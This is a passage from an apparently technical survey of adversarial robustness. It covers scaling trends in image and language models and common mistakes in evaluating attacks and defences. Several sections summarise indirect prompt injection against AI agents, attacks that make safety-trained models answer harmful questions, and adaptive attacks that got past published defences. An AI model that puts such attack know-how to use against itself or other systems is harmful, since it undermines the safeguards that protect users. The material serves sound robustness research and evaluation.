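Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks include colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. Most of these changes are easy to see, and none uses the model's gradients, so they differ from the small perturbations in the theorems on random networks. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

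On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the larger models had usually also seen more images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data almost disappeared:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

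The formula describes a collection of existing models, which also differ in design, training method and data quality. The most robust was DINOv2-G, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images; 10.3% of attacks on it succeeded. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

Training could also make up for size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, one of the smallest models in the comparison, on images overlaid with geometric patterns. On this attack, it came closer to human accuracy than most of the other models they compared with people. The gain carried over to patterns of other shapes but not to new colours.

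These trends may not hold for gradient attacks, which Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work. Paiton and colleagues found that using a larger architecture made little difference to how far inputs were from the decision boundaries of ordinarily trained networks. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images begin to fool people too.

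### Language models from millions to billions of parameters

Language models come in families that share a design and much of their training, so they allow cleaner comparisons of size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families, Pythia from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam. The attacks search for a short string of text that makes a correct answer wrong when added to the input. An added string has no obvious norm, so the paper measures the attacker's strength mainly by the amount of computation used.

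At every model size, the attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, both for models without any defence and for adversarially trained ones. Tests on a small model can therefore show that a failed attack might succeed with more computation, and roughly how the success rate will rise.

The effect of size varied from task to task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Most of the small models were nearly as accurate as the large ones on clean inputs, so a lack of ability does not explain the mixed results.

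Size did help consistently when attacks tried to make Qwen2.5 models answer harmful questions they had refused. The versions tested had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each safety-training example. Their adversarial training experiments support this, since larger models needed fewer perturbed examples to reach the same robustness, although each example took more computation.

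Some of the benefit of adversarial training also appeared only in larger models. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against adversarial strings at the end of a message, then tested them with strings placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Someone who tested only small models would have seen little sign that the defence generalises. When the string came at the beginning of the message, the defence did not carry over reliably at any size.

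More recent tests concern AI agents, which read web pages and files and act on what they find. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, they succeeded in 22.0% of cases against the larger of two Llama models and 29.9% against the smaller. For two Gemma models, the rates were 13.8% for the larger and 63.1% for the smaller. But across all the models tested, larger models were not consistently more robust.

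*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded 47.0% of the time against a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% against one with 14 billion. Rates were lower for smaller models that could do the task. The researchers compressed the larger model's weights to fit it on one graphics card, so the two models differ in more than size. Against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy on clean prompts, the attack succeeded only 27.1% of the time, a much larger difference than the one between the two Qwen models.

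Two public competitions had the same result with commercial systems. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

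In the 2026 competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, but those that worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. Someone who collects attacks on a small, easily fooled model may therefore learn little about which attacks a stronger system has to withstand.

The same model can give different results when the software around it changes. *INFUSE* replayed successful attacks in other agent software, and only 22.4% still worked. A comparison of a small and a large model therefore has to use the same software for both.

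### What makes an extrapolation credible

Researchers can sometimes predict the loss of large models accurately from small ones. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a formula for the loss of models that analyse particle collisions. They used 136 combinations of model size and training computation, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as any in the fit. The formula predicted the loss of all five to within 1%.

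That study had runs at many sizes, a trend that fitted them, and a test on larger models not used in the fit. The test matters most, because many curves can fit the same small models but give different predictions for larger ones. For example, Zimmerli and colleagues' formula based on parameter count alone fits models of up to about 3 billion parameters, but it predicts an attack success rate of zero at 35 billion and negative rates beyond that.

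Loss is also easier to predict than performance on a particular task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that loss can follow a smooth curve while performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. A formula that assumes the same shape for every task will fail on some. The study instead trained a neural network on the histories of existing language models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

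Robustness may scale predictably only after suitable training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined models that search for documents matching a query. Their adversarial robustness improved smoothly with both model size and the amount of data after adversarial training, but no scaling formula fitted it well without that training. Small models trained without a defence would then be a poor basis for predicting the robustness of large models, even undefended ones.

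Howe and colleagues' forecast about robustness still needs such a test. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate on the spam task by less than doubling its own. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it. One could fit the trend to the smaller Pythia models, predict how much computation it takes to attack the 12-billion-parameter one, and compare the prediction with the measured amount. Finding out whether the defender ever gains the advantage would require models larger than any in the study.

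## Which mistakes make a toy demonstration misleading?

The most basic mistake is to treat a flip on an untrained network as evidence about the trained one, when the untrained network would have flipped anyway. An arbitrary threshold, a budget that is large for the input, or a single draw of the weights can also greatly distort the flip rate. A weak attack misleads in the opposite direction by making a toy defence look strong.

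### A flip on an untrained network hardly changes the odds

A test result supports a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

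Suppose someone thinks a certain network has a 50% chance of being fragile after training. They draw its initial weights, change an input by one gradient step and see the output flip. The chance of this flip is perhaps 99% whether the network will end up fragile or robust, because the initial weights come from the same random distribution in both cases. The flip is therefore no evidence about how the network will turn out, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Testing a thousand more untrained networks would not change it.

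Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 became fragile or fairly robust depending on how they trained it, so both outcomes occur. Even if the two probabilities of a flip were 99% and 95%, their ratio would be 1.04, which would raise the 50% probability only to 51%.

Testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights, is far more informative than testing an untrained toy network. Suppose an attack within some budget would fool a fragile network on 95% of images and a robust one on at most half. If the attack fools 95 of 100 randomly chosen images, that result is ordinary for the fragile network but has a probability below one in a billion billion for the robust one. This difference is large enough to overturn almost any prior opinion about whether the network is robust.

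The best defence of the untrained test is that in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the weights, a theorem by Wang and colleagues shows that the fragility persists after training. If an attack can flip the untrained network's output, it can then also flip the trained network's output, so the likelihood ratio is no longer 1 and the test gives some evidence about the trained network.

The reply is right about the ratio, but seeing the flip still adds almost no confidence. If training is certain to be lazy and 99% of random starts flip, someone who knows the theorem is already 99% sure that the trained network will be fragile, and seeing the flip raises that by one percentage point.

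Most practical networks leave the lazy regime, so suppose the chance of lazy training is 5%, and that the trained network has a 50% chance of being fragile if training isn't lazy. The test then raises the probability that the trained network is fragile only from 52.45% to 52.50%. The important question is whether the training is lazy, which we can answer by measuring how far the weights move.

Some evidence also suggests that lazy models are not especially fragile. In the infinitely wide limit, a lazily trained network becomes a kernel machine, which classifies an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel machines with ordinarily trained networks. In some cases where clean accuracy was nearly equal, the kernel machines were up to 40 percentage points more accurate under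 attack on tasks with several classes, and up to 70 points more accurate on two-class tasks.

Yadav and colleagues also tested classifiers whose hidden weights stay random while training adjusts only the output weights. These classifiers usually became more robust as the number of random hidden features grew, so a random hidden layer does not by itself determine the trained classifier's robustness. The results do not contradict Wang and colleagues, because Yadav and colleagues used standard kernels such as the Gaussian, not the neural tangent kernel, and their models had no random initial function.

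### A high flip rate may only confirm the theory

Before running an attack on a random network, one can predict how often it should succeed. For a random linear score whose variance and gradient length are both 1, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of r should flip the score's sign with probability equal to the area under the standard normal curve between −r and r. The table compares this success rate with that of random noise of the same length, for an input of 3,072 numbers.

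| Budget | Share of the input's length | Flipped by a gradient step | Flipped by noise | Flipped by a gradient step after adding 10 to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 68% | 0.6% | fewer than one in a billion |
| 2 | 3.6% | 95% | 1.1% | fewer than one in a billion |
| 3 | 5.4% | 99.7% | 1.7% | fewer than one in a billion |

A demonstration with a 95% success rate at a budget of 2 reproduces a known property of random functions. The data hardly matters, since Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any input distribution. A flip rate of 60% at this budget would be more interesting because it would need an explanation.

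The remedy is to publish the predicted flip rate next to the measured one over a range of budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that success at a single budget depends heavily on which budget the experimenter picks. In the table, that choice alone moves the result from 68% to 99.7%. Plotting flip rate against budget removes the choice and makes departures from the theory visible.

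### The threshold is arbitrary before training

The last column of the table shows how strongly the flip rate depends on where the classes divide. Adding 10 to the score doesn't change the gradient or how far the attacker can move the score. But the scores now cluster around 10 while the class still changes at 0, so a budget of 2 flips almost nothing. Adding only 3 reduces the flip rate at that budget from 95% to 16%.

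In a trained classifier, the labels determine the threshold. Adding 10 to every score of an accurate two-class network whose scores are about 1 in size would put nearly every input in one class and reduce accuracy to about 50%. No labels constrain an untrained network, so its apparent fragility at a given budget may result from the experimenter's choice of zero as the threshold.

An untrained network can acquire such an offset without anyone adding it. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that a deep network's structure can make it assign all inputs to the same class before training. Whether it does depends on how the experimenter preprocesses the data, and on the activation function, the depth and the use of max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Two researchers could therefore attack the same images with the same budget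 and get different flip rates because only one centred the pixel values.

An untrained network may put nearly all inputs in one class, which the experimenter can check by counting the inputs in each class before the attack. If it does, the experimenter can move the threshold to the median score, so that each class gets half the inputs, and report results for both the original and median thresholds. Normalisation layers should also use statistics measured on the network itself rather than their placeholder defaults.

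### A network that guesses has little accuracy to lose

A random ten-class network is right about 10% of the time on balanced data. An attack that uses the correct labels can reduce its accuracy to 0%, a fall of ten percentage points. The same attack can reduce a good trained network's accuracy by more than 90 points.

If the attack ignores the labels and moves every image to one of the other nine classes at random, the flip rate is 100% but accuracy stays at 10%. The attack makes the 10% of right answers wrong and corrects a ninth of the 90% that were wrong, which is also 10% of all answers.

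*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting clean accuracy, which makes an untrained network's low accuracy visible. It also notes that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly for a perturbation to count as adversarial. If a demonstration on an untrained network counts only correctly classified inputs, it discards about nine in ten, and its success rate describes only the inputs that the network classified correctly by luck.

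### How large is the perturbation, and in how many dimensions?

A demonstration that reports the attacker's budget without the size of the input doesn't show whether the perturbation was small. In the units of the table above, an input of ten numbers has a length of about 3.2, so a budget of 3 lets the attacker change it by 95% of its length. For an input of 3,072 numbers, the same budget is 5.4% of the length.

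Carlini and colleagues give upper limits for attack budgets on images. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. On MNIST, half the digits have a differently labelled digit within an ℓ2 distance of 9. At budgets this large, a changed answer may be correct. Experimenters should therefore give the budget as a share of the input's length and, where labels exist, compare it with the distance to the nearest input of another class.

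A toy with few input dimensions also understates the difference between attacks and noise. A gradient step has 55 times the effect of equally long noise on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, but only about 3 times the effect on an input of ten numbers. Noise of length 1 flips the output in roughly 10% of cases with ten inputs, compared with 0.6% with 3,072.

Sutton and colleagues modelled data as two overlapping balls, which show the same loss. With the centres the same distance apart, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 98.9% in 3,072 dimensions to 50.6% in ten. A ten-dimensional version might therefore not reproduce the puzzling case, a classifier that is highly accurate and still easy to fool. An experimenter can match the input dimension of the system of interest, or repeat the test in several dimensions and check whether the relative distance to the boundary shrinks like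 1/√d.

### Noise controls and repeated draws

Without a noise control, readers cannot tell whether the attack found a special direction or whether any change of that length would have worked. Sutton and colleagues ran this control on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a convolutional network on each pair. For every image on which an attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random perturbations and tried them at one, two, five and ten times the ℓ2 length of the attack. Even at ten times the length, the noise rarely changed the network's prediction, although it nearly hid an aeroplane from human viewers.

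The noise has to be the same size as the attack's perturbation, measured in the same norm. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input and checking that they succeed less often than the gradient attack.

Surviving random noise proves little about robustness. If a system fails on one random perturbation in a billion, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

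Many demonstrations use many inputs but only one random network, so the sample looks large but contains a single draw of the weights. In a wide random network with three hidden ReLU layers, the scores of any two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of about 0.6 across draws of the weights, because random layers make different inputs more alike. Part of each score is therefore common to all the inputs and depends only on the draw.

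At a budget of 1, the flip rate averaged over many draws is again 68%, but 89% of inputs flip when the common part is zero and only 19% flip when it is two standard deviations from zero. Adding images would not reduce this spread, and making the network larger may not either. Francazi and colleagues found that networks with an initial bias towards one class are not self-averaging, so a single large network need not resemble the average over all draws.

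The remedy is to count networks rather than images and to report how much the flip rate varies between draws. Bubeck and colleagues' experiments, which used 100 draws for each network size, are a good example of this.

### A weak attack makes a defence look strong

When an attack fails, either no perturbation within the budget would have succeeded or the attack missed one that would have. A failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack rarely misses. If the attack fails on all robust networks and on 10% of fragile ones, a failure raises the probability that a network is robust from 50% to 91%. If it fails on 80% of fragile networks, the probability rises only to 56%.

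Researchers have often overestimated their attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, excluding those with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine depended on making gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the designers had set. The following four results all use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

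| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an ordinary attack no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding rose smoothly with brightness. This approximate gradient was good enough to find perturbations that ordinary attacks had missed.

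The encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept an accuracy of 47% in the researchers' tests. The researchers could not disprove the claims made for adversarial training, so the same kind of scrutiny that exposed weak defences also identified one that withstood it.

A toy network can hide its gradients even without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small greyscale images of ballot bubbles to decide whether a voter had marked them. They then ran the same iterative attack with two loss functions: cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and the difference between the two raw class scores.

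| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, difference of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 28,818 parameters | 32/255 | 49.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, trained with ambiguous marks | 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, trained with ambiguous marks | 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, trained on clear marks only | 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-20, trained on clear marks only | 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

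An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace the whole image, for instance by turning a blank bubble into a filled one. A network that tells the two apart cannot have 100% robust accuracy at this budget, so a measured accuracy of 100% means the attack failed.

The cause was rounding. For one image, the ResNet-20 produced raw scores of 49.2 and −48.6, which correspond to probabilities of almost exactly 1 for the correct class and less than 10⁻⁴² for the other. The software rounded these to 1 and 0. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. That difference was (1, 0) − (1, 0), or zero, so the attack never moved from its starting point. The difference between the raw scores still has a nonzero gradient when the network is this confident.

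This problem is likely on easy toy tasks because a network can become extremely confident on them. Some of the robustness was real, however, since the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks still classified 92.1% of images correctly at 32/255 under the better attack. Distinguishing real from apparent robustness requires comparing the two losses.

The choice of software library can also make a demonstration misleading. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks in a benchmark called AttackBench. They plotted accuracy against attack budget and scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best curve obtained from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, a popular iterative attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the loss function or the number of restarts. An experimenter using the weaker version could wrongly conclude that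 a defence works.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
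- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The ballot networks showed two of these signs. The unlimited attack failed on most images, and one ResNet-20's apparent robustness rose from 16.8% to 64.4% as the budget grew. Before concluding that kernel machines are robust, Yadav and colleagues looked for such signs by adding an attack that does not need gradients.

Carlini and colleagues add that an attack should run for enough steps that doubling the number finds no more perturbations, and that an attack on an image should count as successful if any of the methods tried works on it. Above all, the attacker should know how the defence works and adapt the attack to it. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

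Later work supports this warning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) built new attacks on thirteen more defences, when researchers already knew about misleading gradients. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences from leading publications.

*Auto-ART* (2026) still lists misleading gradients as a recurring pitfall and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent systems. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how sensitive robustness tests are to the attack's settings and implementation.

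The same mistake has appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied defences against attackers who try to reconstruct a model's training data. These defences changed the gradients that the attacks depend on, but researchers had still tested them with the same fixed attacks and settings as before. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

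Even with a strong attack, reporting only an average can give an incomplete picture. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack, and proposes searching for the samples that fail at the smallest perturbations.

For language models, a failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that gradient search works less well on text, because an attacker must swap whole tokens instead of adjusting numbers slightly, and that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Third-party checks are also expensive. A defence on a small language model that survives one automated attack is worth testing further, but there is still little reason to trust it.

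### What a toy network can establish

An untrained network is useful for debugging an attack because the right answer is known in advance. With the random linear score and a budget of 1, working code should flip about 68% of inputs. If it flips none, it is probably stepping in the wrong direction. If it flips about 0.6%, as random noise would, its steps are probably unrelated to the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of check, testing a new attack on models deliberately made insecure.

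However, the check covers only easy conditions. If an untrained two-class network gives raw scores of 1 and −1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the gradient is large enough for an attack to follow. The attack that failed on the ballot networks would have worked on this one. Before relying on the code, an experimenter should also run it on a trained, highly confident network that is known to be vulnerable to attack.

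A toy network can also test a theorem's prediction, including at sizes the proof doesn't cover. An untrained network is the right object for testing a theorem about initial weights, such as Montanari and Wu's, but the test must be able to show that the prediction is wrong. When the attack is allowed large changes to the input, a 100% flip rate is compatible with many theories. A better test measures the distance to the decision boundary as a fraction of the input's norm, which should fall about tenfold when the input dimension rises from 100 to 10,000.

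Finally, a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. If one untrained network flips under a small perturbation, it is false that no network of that design can be flipped this way. The designers of the random-resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues refuted them by carrying it out. But the counterexample must fall within the claim's scope. A flip in an untrained network does not refute a claim about trained networks, or a claim about errors when there is no correct answer.

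| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The attack code computes useful gradients | Flip rates on untrained networks that match the predicted ones, with noise of equal length as a control |
| The attack code works on trained networks | Success on a confident trained network that is known to be fragile |
| Random networks of this design flip as a theorem predicts | Distances to the boundary over many draws and several input dimensions |
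| A claim that no network of this kind can be fooled is false | One verified counterexample of that kind |
| Training made the network more or less fragile | The same attack before and after training, over several draws |
| This trained system is vulnerable | Errors on correctly labelled inputs, within a stated budget, on that system |
| This trained system is robust | A proof, or the failure of several strong attacks adapted to the system, with no signs of misleading gradients |
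| Larger systems will behave in the same way | Trained models of several sizes, and a prediction that holds on a larger one |
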